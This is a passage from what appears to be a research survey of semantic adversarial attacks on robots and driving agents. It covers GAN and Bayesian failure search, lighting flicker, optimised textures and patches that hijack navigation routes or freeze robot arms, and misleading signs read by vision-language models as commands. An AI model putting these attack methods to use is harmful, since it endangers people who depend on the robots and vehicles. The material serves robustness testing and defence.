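A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. Here the generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into a set of scene parameters, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a set of parameters came from the 100 kept scenes, $S$, and not from the generator. Training solves

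$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim S}[\log D(\mu)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The discriminator is trained to raise this quantity by distinguishing the two sources, and the generator is trained to lower it by producing parameters that resemble the kept ones. Both networks have only two layers, since they handle a few scene parameters rather than whole images. Neither the agent nor the simulator has to be differentiable, because the GAN receives only lists of parameters.

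Running the agent takes far longer than training the GAN, so Hamdi and colleagues added a step they call boosting, which reuses what the first generator learned. They drew new scenes from that generator, ran the agent in them, added the results to the original pool, again selected the 100 scenes where the agent performed worst, and trained a second generator on those. To save time, they ran only a tenth as many new scenes as the original pool held and added each to the pool five times.

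Hamdi and colleagues tested the method on three systems. The first was YOLOv3, an object detector from 2018, which had to recognise 12 kinds of object in rendered images. Eight parameters described the camera's distance and angle, the direction of the light and the object's colour. They rendered 20,000 images for each kind of object and counted the detector as failing if its confidence in the right answer was 0.3 or lower.

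The driving agent ran in CARLA, where the parameters were the camera's height, its pitch (tilt up or down) and the weather. The agent failed if it completed three or fewer of five routes. For the racing drone, the parameters were the positions of three, four or five points that set the shape of the course, and the drone failed if it passed 70% or fewer of the gates. Each pool held 1,000 scenes in both tests.

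The baselines included uniform random sampling and several standard models fitted to the same data. The table gives the share of each method's scenes that caused a failure.

| Method | YOLOv3, average of 12 kinds | Driving, straight | Driving, one turn | Driving between two random points | Drone, 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 45.7% | 8% | 18% | 48% | 16% |
| Support vector machine | 45.8% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
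| Gaussian process regression | 45.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| Single Gaussian | 47.0% | 54% | 30% | 64% | 28.7% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 56.1% | not run | not run | not run | not run |
| GAN | 74.5% | 100% | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| GAN with boosting | 80.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Small differences in the detector column mean little. The random baseline has a failure rate of 45.7%, but the paper also reports 37.1% for the full pool of detector images, which came from the same uniform ranges. The 45.7% is based on 3,000 test images, so chance does not explain the gap of almost nine points. The GAN's lead is much larger than this gap.

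In driving, though, two simple methods did as well as the GAN. With only three parameters, 1,000 scenes are enough for a grid of ten values per parameter, so even a basic model can learn where the failures are. A grid of 20,000 images over the detector's eight parameters would have fewer than four values per parameter, and a grid of 1,000 scenes for a drone course with five movable points would have only two. The single Gaussian did worse in driving, probably because its one smooth peak covered many harmless scenes as well as the failing ones.

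The failure rates also do not measure how similar the scenes were. Hamdi and colleagues report each method's average spread per parameter, which would be 0.577 for uniform sampling on their scale from −1 to 1. For driving between two random points, the boosted GAN and Gaussian process regression both had a 100% failure rate, but their spreads were 0.058 and 0.700. For driving with one turn, the boosted GAN's spread was 0.001, so its 100 failing scenes were practically the same scene. Boosting may have contributed to this, because it enters each new scene five times and the second set of 100 may therefore contain as few as 20 different scenes. A generator like this is a reliable attack, but it does not achieve the original aim of describing the whole set of failures.

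Warner and colleagues found the same trade-off with their truck. The method that caused crashes in 94.6% of episodes kept finding much the same pattern. The other method repeatedly keeps the worst 30% of samples and retrains a diffusion model on them, much as *SADA* retrains its GAN. It caused far fewer crashes, but they were more varied and came from more plausible disturbances.

Some of these failures may not count as semantic attacks, because a person might have failed too. The drone failed on courses with very sharp turns or gates placed very close together, and Hamdi and colleagues did not test whether a human pilot could fly them. Warner and colleagues did check their results for fairness, and found that four of the nine crashes produced by the diffusion model were unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough.

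### Why camera position mattered more than weather

Of the three driving parameters, weather had the least effect, while small changes to the camera's height and pitch made the agent fail. Hamdi and colleagues suggest this is because the agent was trained in several kinds of weather but always with the same camera setup, so it learned to ignore differences in weather but never had to handle a different view of the road.

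Recent navigation systems can still be sensitive to camera pitch. *CanonNav* (2026) compares several of them as the pitch changes. In a simulated city with subgoals 20 metres apart, ViPlanner's success rate fell by 50.34 percentage points and LiMo's by 24.66, while NavDP's rose by 9.80.

Training on varied cameras helps, as the explanation predicts, but performance can still fall when a camera is outside the training range. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) trains a VLN system with many cameras and gives it a description of the one it is using. Tilting the camera to 30 degrees below horizontal, 20 degrees beyond anything in training, lowered the system's success rate from 62.7% to 56.0%. With a lens 20 degrees wider than the widest in training, its success rate in buildings used in training fell to 23% of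 its normal level.

### Searching for the shape of a vehicle

An object's shape is harder to search than camera height, which is a single number, because a detailed 3D model has hundreds or thousands of corners. *ADV3D* (2023), from the self-driving company Waabi, describes a vehicle's shape with only five numbers. Three come from a statistical analysis of existing 3D models of cars, vans and pickup trucks, and each stays within the range found in those models. The other two stretch the vehicle's length and width by factors of 0.8 to 1.3. These limits let the search produce unusual vehicles but rule out implausible shapes, such as a body covered in spikes.

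The Waabi researchers rebuilt 100 stretches of real highway driving as simulations. In each one, they changed the shape of the nearest vehicle ahead of the self-driving car, which senses its surroundings with lidar (laser ranging). The search maximises the sum over time of a cost with three parts:

$$C_t = \ell_{\text{det}} + 0.1\,\ell_{\text{pred}} + 0.5\,c_{\text{plan}}.$$

These measure errors in detecting other vehicles and in predicting their movements, and how uncomfortable the planned drive is. The researchers left collisions out of the cost because including them would have made the objective sparse.

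The search method is Bayesian optimisation with a budget of 100 queries per scenario, of which the first 11 set up the surrogate. The surrogate's kernel, the formula for how strongly one result informs the prediction for another shape, is the Matérn 3/2 kernel. For two shapes that differ by a distance $r$ in one dimension, it is

$$k(r) = \left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{3}\,r}{\ell}\right)e^{-\sqrt{3}\,r/\ell},$$

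with $\ell$ set to 0.1. If each dimension runs from 0 to 1, two shapes that differ by 0.1 in one dimension have a correlation of 0.48, and at 0.3 the correlation is only 0.03. The kernel multiplies the values for all five dimensions, so two shapes that differ by 0.1 in every one have a correlation of about 0.03 as well. The researchers chose this kernel because slightly different shapes can get very different results. The price is that each query says little about distant shapes, and this gets worse with every added dimension.

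They compared search methods, apparently on a single scenario. Average precision measures detection quality (100% is best), and prediction error is the distance between predicted and true positions. Jerk measures how abruptly the car's acceleration changes.

| Search | Queries | GPU hours | Average precision | Prediction error | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.2 | 98.7% | 4.70 | 0.090 |
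| Grid, 3 values per dimension | 243 | 47.8 | 52.7% | 5.98 | 0.090 |
| Random | 500 | 98.3 | 52.4% | 6.10 | 0.090 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 19.6 | 50.3% | 7.87 | 0.111 |
| Every vehicle in a library | 746 | 146.6 | 52.7% | 7.91 | 0.090 |

Bayesian optimisation did the most damage overall with the fewest queries. It did only modestly more damage than the other methods, since every method cut average precision by almost half and the library search matched it on prediction error, but it used a fifth of the GPU time of random search. The library result is also worrying, because one of 746 ready-made vehicle models, with no special design, was enough to ruin detection in that scenario.

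Searching in closed loop made the attack much more effective. Shapes found with the self-driving car fixed to its recorded path did almost no harm once the car could react. Over the 100 scenarios, average precision was 88.2% without an attack, 88.3% with shapes found on the fixed path and 80.1% with shapes found in closed loop. The closed-loop attack also raised average sideways acceleration from 0.194 to 0.265 m/s², which makes the ride less comfortable but is far from causing a crash.

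Poor detection did not always lead to poor driving either. On ten scenarios, a search aimed only at detection cut average precision from 88.7% to 69.6% but slightly lowered sideways acceleration. The search with the combined cost harmed detection less but raised sideways acceleration by more than half.

### Changing the light in a house

Anyone can change the lighting around a household robot by switching a lamp on or off. In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) searched over indoor lighting in the AI2-THOR simulator with two navigation models, SPOC and FLaRe. FLaRe is a version of SPOC trained further with reinforcement learning. The tasks were object-goal navigation, fetching an object, and visiting every room of a house.

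The static attack has one parameter, the brightness of a single light that covers the whole scene. In each round, the attack runs the robot at a slightly brighter and a slightly darker setting. It scores both runs by the robot's distance from the goal at every step, with later steps counting more, and moves towards the setting where the robot did worse. Occasionally it moves the other way to keep the search from getting stuck. The attack stops as soon as the robot fails.

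The dynamic attack starts from the brightness the static attack found. At every step, it computes what the robot would do next with the light on and with it off, and flips the switch if that would turn the robot further from its goal. This is easy in a simulator, but with a real robot the attacker would need copies of the robot's software and the house.

The table shows attack success rates for the two navigation-only tasks. A trial counts as a successful attack when the robot succeeds under normal light and fails under attack.

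| Attack | SPOC, find object | SPOC, visit rooms | FLaRe, find object | FLaRe, visit rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random brightness | 23.23% | 23.75% | 12.20% | 15.08% |
| Genetic search over wall textures | 54.90% | 50.62% | 37.57% | 45.53% |
| Static light | 60.38% | 52.44% | 47.27% | 57.48% |
| Static light, then switching | 96.23% | 70.73% | 52.73% | 74.80% |

These rates probably overstate the effect of the light. SPOC's 23.23% and 60.38% cannot both be fractions of the same set of clean successes among 200 episodes. The most likely fractions are 23 of 99 and 64 of 106, which suggests that the robot's results varied from run to run even in normal light. The static attack also reruns each episode many times and stops at the first failure. If a robot fails one rerun in ten by chance, ten reruns will produce at least one failure in 65% of episodes. Rerunning each episode equally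 often at an unchanged brightness would separate the effect of light from chance, but the study did not do this. The random brightness attack gets only one try per episode, so it is the fairest guide to how much ordinary changes in lighting matter.

The highest rates also depend on constant flicker. With at most three switches per episode, the attack on SPOC's object search succeeded 65.09% of the time, hardly better than static light. Without a limit, it succeeded 96.23% of the time, compared with 85.85% when the same number of switches came at random moments. So most of the increase came from the flickering itself and a smaller part from its timing. In this study "off" means a brightness of zero, so a person would also struggle to find objects while the light kept going out.

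Other evidence on lighting is mixed. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, policies succeeded 90–100% of the time across shadows, colour shifts and 500-fold changes in brightness, but they needed the wrist camera to stay close to its usual position. The vision-language models inside some newer robots seem vulnerable to lighting changes. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) reports that searching over the position and strength of light sources significantly worsened such models' answers about images, though it did not test navigation.

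*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also searches for failures of VLN agents, but rewrites the robot's instructions instead of changing the light. Its tool favours instructions that have already exposed errors, and it found 23–34% more failures than the best of three baselines.

### What an episode costs

How long each simulated run takes largely determines which search methods are practical for an attacker or tester. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes about 800 million random runs of a very simple traffic simulator over three weeks. They produced 5,020 failures in four scenarios, or roughly one in 160,000 runs. One driving test in *SADA* takes 15 minutes, and at that speed, finding a single failure that rare would take more than four years on average.

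| Simulated system | Time per run | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in a simple traffic simulator | about 0.002 seconds, over all computers used | 800 million |
| Commercial truck planner | about 47 seconds | 2,000 |
| Lidar-based car on a rebuilt highway | about 12 minutes of GPU time | 100 per scenario |
| Driving agent in CARLA | 15 minutes | 1,000 |

In CARLA, 1,000 runs take 250 hours if they run one after another. Hamdi and colleagues gave Bayesian optimisation 10,000 steps in their tests on the detector. The same number of steps would have taken more than 100 days in the driving tests, and extra computers would not have helped much because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. They therefore left Bayesian optimisation out as a baseline in the driving and drone tests.

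Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, report that starting CARLA from the same random seed does not reproduce the same run, so a tester has to simulate each scene several times. They also consider the most realistic simulators, which use neural networks to generate the sensor data, too resource-intensive for repeated runs at present.

Each added parameter multiplies the computing time for any method that tries to cover the whole space. Three values for each of the five shape parameters in *ADV3D* make 243 combinations, but ten values would make 100,000, which would take almost 20,000 GPU hours. *ADV3D* also tried moving the corners of a 3D vehicle model separately, which meant searching over 756 coordinates. This did as much damage as the five-parameter search only when the corners could move by up to a metre, and at that point the vehicle no longer looked real.

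A physical test takes more resources than any of these simulations, so *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses Bayesian methods to choose which tests to run on real hardware. Camera viewpoint is one of the parameters.

### Whether simulated failures happen to real robots

A search tests the robot and the simulator together, so some of the weaknesses it finds may exist only in the simulator. *SADA* shows that an attack found with simple graphics can do worse than random guessing on a more realistic target. Hamdi and colleagues trained their generator on a crude 3D model of a car, and 96.4% of the camera and light directions it produced made YOLOv3 miss that car. On a detailed car model, the same directions never fooled the detector, while random directions did 26.0% of the time. An attack learned on the detailed car did transfer to the crude one,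 where it worked 90.4% of the time, compared with 70.4% for random directions.

They also used a phone to photograph a toy motorbike lit by an office spotlight. Directions from the generator fooled the detector in 21% of the photographs, compared with 4.3% for random directions. The attacks had much higher success rates in simulation.

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) compared simulated failures with those of a physical LeoRover, a small wheeled robot. When the simulation predicted a failure, the real robot failed 95% of the time, but the simulation predicted only 67% of the real failures. The attack added patches of noise to the camera image, so, unlike a search over lighting, the test did not depend on whether simulated light or weather looks real.

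One reason for the gap is that real cameras can adjust to dim light. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), researchers dimmed the workspace of a real robot arm from 519 to 45 lux and tested four policies ten times at each level. No policy's number of successes changed by more than one. A small effect could have gone unnoticed with so few trials, but the estimated chance of an average drop of 20 percentage points or more was only 2.4%.

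## Changing the appearance of objects with gradient methods

*ADV3D* described the shape of a vehicle with five numbers, few enough for a black-box search. A texture of 512 by 512 points with three colour values each contains 786,432 numbers, and testing them one at a time would take a simulated run for each. Attackers with white-box access use gradients instead, because a single backward calculation through the robot's model estimates the effect of a small change to every number.

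### From the robot's action back to a surface

The main obstacle is the renderer, which draws the camera's view of the scene. *UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) compares seven simulators and datasets for driving and drones, including CARLA, none of which is differentiable. These seven produce only an image, while a differentiable renderer also computes how the image would change if, for example, a chair were slightly redder.

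Let $\mu$ be the colours on the object's surface, $o$ the image, $a$ the robot's output and $L$ a loss, a number that falls as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants. The chain rule of calculus links them:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial o}\,\frac{\partial o}{\partial \mu}.$$

The middle factor comes from the robot's model, which is why the attacker needs the model's weights. The last comes from the renderer.

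Suppose the robot gives the wrong doorway a probability of 0.10, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, or 2.30. Brightening one point on a sofa by 0.1 brightens the matching pixel by only 0.05, because the lamp lights that side weakly, and this lowers the loss by 0.0002. But if the attacker shifts 10,000 points by 0.1, each in whichever direction lowers the loss, and the effects add up, the loss falls by 2 and the probability of the wrong doorway rises to 0.74. In practice the effects don't add up exactly, so attackers take small steps and recalculate the gradient dozens or thousands of times.

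Rendering a whole scene differentiably is slow, and differentiable renderers cannot simulate a moving robot. Recent attacks therefore use a differentiable renderer only for the object under attack and paste the result into the ordinary simulator's image. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated robot arms. Each update took about 7 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for rendering the entire scene differentiably. The attack was less effective when the object's position and angle were not matched between the two renderers, with the arms failing 65.8% of their tasks instead of 88.1%.

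### Why one view is not enough

A gradient from one image can improve only the part of the surface that the image shows. When Phute and colleagues optimised the texture of a sphere, it changed significantly only on the side facing the camera. The usual remedy is to average the loss over many viewpoints, distances and lighting conditions, a technique called expectation over transformation.

Averaging cannot make a flat patch work equally well from every angle, because the patch looks very narrow from the side. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond the Patch*, using a simulated robot gripper with a camera on its wrist. When viewed almost straight on, a flat patch drew the gripper to the wrong object in 73.0% of episodes, and a textured 3D object did so in 78.0%. At angles of 70 to 90 degrees, the rates fell to 10.6% for the patch and 34.2% for the 3D object.

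Distance causes a different problem because fine detail disappears from far away. Lee and colleagues first optimised the texture using distant views to set its broad pattern, then used closer views to add detail. This drew the gripper to the wrong object in 80.4% of episodes, compared with 73.7% when they mixed all distances from the start.

The robot may also turn away from the object. The gripper failed in only 15.2% of episodes when the attack was optimized just to push its action away from the correct one, because it could recover once the object left its view. The failure rate rose to 81.8% when the attack was optimized to draw the gripper towards the object, which kept the object in view. A navigating robot could likewise recover as it passes a painted chair.

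### Three attacks on navigating robots

An early attack of this kind targeted embodied question answering, in which an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house, navigates to the relevant object and answers a question such as "What room is the chessboard located in?" *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang et al., 2020) used white-box access to an agent called PACMAN to try to lower the probability of the correct answer or, in separate navigation tests, to make the agent stop early.

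The agent answers from a history of views, so the attack first estimates how much each past view contributes to the answer. It selects the three most influential views and alters the objects in them, usually about five. For each object, it averages the loss over five viewpoints one metre away. No pixel in the rendered image could change by more than 32 steps out of 255. The method can change shapes as well as textures, but the main results come from changing textures alone, which was more effective under the same limit.

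The textures reduced the agent's accuracy from 50.2% to 6.2% when it started 10 steps from the target, and from 39.9% to 3.4% when it started 50 steps away. Two earlier attacks designed for still scenes reduced accuracy to 13–17%. The same textures also reduced accuracy to 8–10% on new questions about the same object and to 7–8% from new starting points.

The attack's effect on navigation depended on how far the agent started from its target. From 50 steps away, the agent normally closed about a third of the distance, but only 2% under attack. From 10 steps away, the attack made almost no difference to where the agent ended up, because the agent normally moved very little from there. These figures come from the differentiable renderer that Liu and colleagues used to design the textures. The textures also worked in the simulator's original renderer, but less well.

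The second study moved from questions to route instructions and gave the attacker a more ambitious goal. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, repainted a single object so that a robot reaching it would drop its instruction and follow a route of the attacker's choice. The robot's model was HAMT, which *AdvNav* later attacked with noise. The attacker needs HAMT's weights and a 3D model of the house. The loss is

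$$L = -\sum_{t} \ln \pi(\hat{v}_t \mid I, h_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the robot gives to the next stop $\hat{v}_t$ on the attacker's route, given the instruction $I$ and everything it has seen so far, $h_t$. If a route has three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is 2.41, and the last step accounts for two-thirds of it. The optimisation therefore works hardest on the step that the robot is least willing to take.

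The attacker does not know what instruction the robot will be given or how it will reach the object. Yang and colleagues therefore optimised each texture over several episodes that passed the same spot, then tested it in the same house with a new instruction and a new path to the object. They ran trajectory attacks on 273 such cases from the R2R benchmark and 254 from RxR, which has longer instructions and routes. The first row of the table shows results for a simpler version of the attack, meant only to make the robot stop.

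| Outcome | R2R, no attack | R2R, attack | RxR, no attack | RxR, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the object | 0.98% | 75.98% | 14.17% | 25.20% |
| Ends at the attacker's destination | 3.66% | 21.61% | 5.51% | 20.47% |
| Visits the attacker's destination at any point | 11.36% | 38.46% | 35.43% | 78.74% |
| Reaches the instructed goal | 82.42% | 53.85% | 59.06% | 25.59% |

On RxR, the robot visited the attacker's destination in 78.74% of cases under attack, but it already did so in 35.43% of cases without an attack. The attack was better at keeping the robot from its original goal than at making it stop where the attacker wanted. On R2R, the share of runs that reached the instructed goal fell by 29 percentage points, while the share that ended at the attacker's destination rose by only 18 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that RxR robots were harder to stop because their training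 had taught them to expect long routes.

The attack generalised better with more varied training. The share of test runs that ended at the attacker's destination rose from 12.9% with one instruction per training route to 19.1% with three. The number of rendered stops had a larger effect, as rendering only the spot beside the object gave a share of 4.1%, and adding the next two stops raised it to 19.1%.

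Attacks worked better with larger objects. Yang and colleagues scored how closely the robot's path matched the attacker's intended path, with 100 for identical paths. The score was 1.5 points higher for each additional percentage point of the view that the object covered, averaged along the attack route. Sofas and tables were especially effective, probably because of their size. Mentioning the object in the instruction made no detectable difference.

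The researchers made the attack somewhat easier by moving the robot along the correct route until it reached the object, and only then letting it choose its own actions. The results therefore leave out cases where the robot would have gone wrong earlier or taken another route.

In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) attacked object-goal navigation by putting a patch on the goal object, such as a television, so that the robot's detector would miss it. The robot used Mask R-CNN, a standard object detector, to recognise objects and a separate module to decide where to go. The attacker needs white-box access to the detector but not to the other module.

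The patch has a colour image and an opacity mask, which sets how much of the object shows through at each point. The optimisation has two stages:

1. Place virtual cameras in circles around the object, and keep the viewpoints from which the detector recognises it.
2. Optimise the colours over those viewpoints with the opacity fixed, then optimise the opacity mask in the same way.

An attacker could print the patch on transparent film and stick it to the object. The table compares the robot's success rates with this patch and with a texture, made using Liu and colleagues' method, that covers the whole object.

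| Object to find | No attack | Full texture | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Plant | 93.75% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Bed | 94.11% | 94.11% | 94.11% |
| Chair | 100% | 100% | 83.33% |
| Sofa | 100% | 100% | 78.57% |
| Toilet | 81.25% | 75% | 56.25% |
| Average | 94.85% | 84.44% | 72.46% |

The tests were probably small. The percentages for plants, beds, sofas and toilets are consistent with sets of 14 to 17 episodes, so one episode would change the rate by 6 or 7 points. The average drop of 22 points is more reliable than any one row, but the comparison with the full texture depends heavily on a few episodes.

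In a separate test on views of a television, the detector missed it in 19.0% of views with no patch, 29.8% with a random patch and 98.4% with the full method. Optimising the colours for 20 viewpoints instead of one raised the miss rate from 73.6% to 89.3%. Chen, Tu and colleagues describe the test set as 100 viewpoints not used in the optimisation, but 100 views would give whole-number percentages. The reported figures all fit 121 views, close to the 120 the researchers sampled in total, so the test may have included the training views.

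The robot still found the television in 60% of episodes. It sees many views on its way and may need only a few good ones. A difference between renderers may also have weakened the patch. The Habitat simulator used for the navigation tests doesn't support transparent materials, so the patch looked more conspicuous there than intended. The study never tested a properly transparent version on a navigating robot.

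### An image that matches another place

Gradient methods can also change how a robot interprets an image without changing the scene. *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems* (Islam, Salman et al., 2024) describes an attack on LM-Nav, which guides an outdoor robot using a stored map of photographs. LM-Nav picks out landmarks from an instruction, such as "a fire hydrant", and uses a model called CLIP to look for matching photographs. CLIP converts images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, which should be similar when an image and a phrase have similar meanings.

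The attack edits a stored photograph $x_0$ by a small amount $\Delta x$ to minimise

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(x_0 + \Delta x) - f(x_{\text{target}})\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is CLIP and $x_{\text{target}}$ is the phrase or image that the attacker wants the photograph to match. A photograph of an empty path still looks like an empty path, but its embedding now says "fire hydrant". The attacker plants false landmarks along a route to a chosen destination and makes the real ones harder to match.

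The attack changed all 20 test routes. The planned route ended at the attacker's destination in 90% of cases on the larger map but only 30% on the smaller one. Islam and colleagues attribute the failures to the way LM-Nav adds up its landmark scores, which can favour an earlier stop over the final one.

This attack is a borderline case because, like Raven's false position reports, it is semantic only in its outcome. The attacker chooses where the robot goes and which landmarks it "recognises" on the way, but does this by adding near-invisible pixel noise to the robot's stored map. Islam and colleagues say their method could also produce physical objects or patterns to place in the scene, which would make it an appearance attack, but in 2024 they were still exploring whether this was possible.

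### From simulated houses to printed objects

None of these navigation studies put an altered object in front of a real robot. Later work has done so, mostly with robot arms. Tests on arms can show that a texture still works after it is printed and seen through a real camera, but an arm works at close range on a table, while a navigating robot may see the same object only briefly from across a room. In 2025, Wang and colleagues still described research on attacks against navigation agents as relatively limited.

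Lee and colleagues wrapped cubes and cylinders in printed textures and tested them on a Fetch robot with a camera on its wrist. The arm went to the wrong object in 50% to 73% of trials, compared with 72% to 76% in simulation. Textures optimised against one image-processing network also transferred to policies that used a different one, drawing the simulated gripper to the wrong object in 57% to 71% of episodes.

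The targets have also changed, with *Tex3D* attacking VLA policies. It gives more weight to the moments when the view changes fastest, such as the start of a grasp. Across four sets of simulated tasks, it raised the average failure rate of OpenVLA from 24.1% to 88.1% and of the newer $\pi_{0.5}$ from 2.8% to 69.3%. In physical tests, 3D-printed objects with *Tex3D* textures made the arm fail about 67% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for flat patches.

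Transfer between policy families was much weaker. Textures designed on OpenVLA made $\pi_{0.5}$ fail 28% to 37% of simulated tasks, so an attacker who guesses the wrong model loses about half the effect.

*R-PGA* (2026) designs camouflage with Gaussian splatting, a rendering method that rebuilds a scene as many soft, coloured blobs and is differentiable throughout. A more faithful renderer should reduce the mismatch that made Liu and colleagues' textures less effective in their simulator's original renderer.

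### Patches with recognisable content

Most optimised textures look like coloured static or smeared paint. Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, can make an attack look like an ordinary picture. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses one in DURA, an attack on robot arms. DURA starts with an ordinary image, converts it into the diffusion model's compressed internal form and adds some noise. The model then removes the noise over 200 steps. After each step, the attack shifts the image towards one that makes the robot take a chosen action, such as staying still. It also pulls the result back towards what the model would have produced without an attack, which helps to preserve recognisable content.

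With white-box access, the attacker uses the gradient to adjust the image. With black-box access, the attacker tries 2,048 random variations of the image for each update, records the actions the robot's policy predicts for each variation, and adjusts the image towards the ones that worked best. The default 100 updates require 204,800 variations per patch. The attacker could run that many on a server with a copy of the policy, but not on a physical robot.

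The table gives the share of simulated tasks that failed. Han and colleagues call this the attack success rate, but it includes tasks that the robot would have failed anyway.

| Condition | OpenVLA | $\pi_0$-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary picture as a patch | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| DURA, white-box | 100% | 100% |
| DURA, black-box | 86.0% | 100% |
| DURA, black-box, designed on a model trained with real-robot data | 79.3% | not reported |

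Placing any patch in view, even an ordinary picture, raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 points, so the ordinary picture is the right baseline for measuring the attack. Relative to that baseline, the patch designed with access to the model's gradient raised the failure rate by 60.5 points. The increase fell to 46.5 points without gradient access and to 39.8 points when the patch was designed on a different version of the model. Under black-box attack, one set of tasks still failed 100% of the time, while another failed 68% of the time. The attack was no less effective on $\pi_0$-FAST without white-box access, so the effect of losing that access depends on the robot's model.

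Attacks that rely entirely on transfer did far worse. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) designs a single patch to work across scenes, viewpoints and models. In Han and colleagues' tests, the patch made $\pi_0$-FAST fail 26.0% of tasks, only about 5 percentage points more than the ordinary picture did.

Han and colleagues also printed a DURA patch and showed it to a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm froze when the patch came into view, carried on when they removed it and froze again when it returned. This shows that the patch caused the freezing, but a single demonstration gives no failure rate. The researchers used automatic image-quality scores to judge how natural the patches looked, which cannot replace asking people whether they would notice one on a workbench.

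### Whether an optimised texture is just painted noise

Li and colleagues, who attacked household robots with lighting, argue that robots are unlikely to meet such artificial textures in everyday homes, so the resulting errors have limited practical relevance. A stronger version of this objection is that the textures are pixel noise applied to an object's surface, since Liu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both limited their changes with the same kind of norm bound that defines a pixel-noise attack.

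The control experiments mostly support the stronger version of the objection. In *Tex3D*, repainting an object plain green, red, yellow or blue raised OpenVLA's failure rate on one set of tasks from 15.6% to between 18.8% and 24.4%. Random noise on the surface raised it to 24.6%, and the optimised texture raised it to 95.8%. The robot could cope with an unusual colour, so the damage came from the particular pattern. The objection also applies to DURA's recognisable pictures, because what a picture shows does not explain why the arm freezes.

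A painted texture is physical, so unlike noise added to the image stream, it must keep working as distance, angle and light change. The printed objects show that some textures do. The texture also persists, so one repainted sofa could affect every robot that passes it, including robots with instructions the attacker never saw. But because the texture is visible, people can find and remove it, which they can't do with noise inside the robot's software.

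Optimised textures fit the definition of a semantic attack, and they matter for security because an attacker would place them on purpose. Li and colleagues point out that robots rarely meet such patterns by chance, which is a good reason to leave them out of estimates of everyday reliability. Plain repainting is a better test of whether a robot can interpret ordinary scenes, and in *Tex3D* the robots largely passed it.

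## Placing misleading text in the scene

Misleading text uses words that anyone can read, unlike an optimised texture, whose pattern usually means nothing to people. The attacker needs no gradients and may need little more than a printer, but the attack works only if the robot's model can read. Some object detectors ignore writing, so a false sign does not affect them. The vision-language models (VLMs) in newer robots read well, as engineers intend.

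### Signs as evidence and signs as instructions

A useful robot cannot ignore signs, since a notice that a corridor is closed should change its route even if its operator told it to go that way. But a VLM receives the operator's instruction as text and the sign as part of an image, then combines the two into a plan, and nothing in the image reliably shows who put the sign up. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue et al., 2026) calls this problem trust boundary confusion. In ordinary software, a trust boundary separates the commands of authorised users from outside data, which the program may process but should not obey.

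Chang and colleagues give the example of three signs that all tell a car to turn right. One directs it around a roadblock, one has nothing to do with its journey, and one would send it over a cliff. The car will crash if it ignores all three signs or obeys all three.

Misleading text can act as a label or as a command. A label describes the scene falsely, for example by calling a box a cup or a damaged roof sound, so the robot continues its task with wrong information. A command tells the robot to do something else, such as stop. A model may resist one and not the other, because a label has to override what the robot can see, while a command has to override the operator's instructions.

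### From typographic attacks to SceneTAP

Labels came first. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, trace these "typographic attacks" to Goh and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that CLIP would classify an object as whatever a handwritten label on it said. CLIP, which LM-Nav used to match landmarks with photographs, scores an image $x$ against a phrase $t$ by comparing the directions of their embeddings, $f(x)$ and $g(t)$:

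$$s(x,t) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}.$$

A photograph of a cup should score highly against the phrase "a cup". But a photograph of the written word "cup" can score highly too, because written words in an image also affect its embedding.

Iranmanesh and Liu tested misleading text on a simulated household robot that has to find an object and carry it somewhere else. They modified the robot to use CLIP to score each detected object against the goal's name and to treat a score above about 0.28 as a match. In ordinary scenes the goal scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25, so the threshold separated them. A sticker with the goal's name scored in the same range as the goal, so no threshold could accept one and reject the other.

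The researchers put one sticker in each scene, where the robot would see it before the real object. They used 59 episodes in which the robot normally picked up the right object and carried it to its destination. With the sticker present, the robot picked up something else in 40 of them (67.8%), and in 37 of those 40 it picked up the sticker itself. It could lift the sticker only because the simulator attaches any nearby object to the gripper without modelling contact. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a label can send a robot to the wrong place than that it can make a robot deliver the wrong object. The researchers had added CLIP to the robot themselves, and they say that the robot's original detector is not vulnerable to text.

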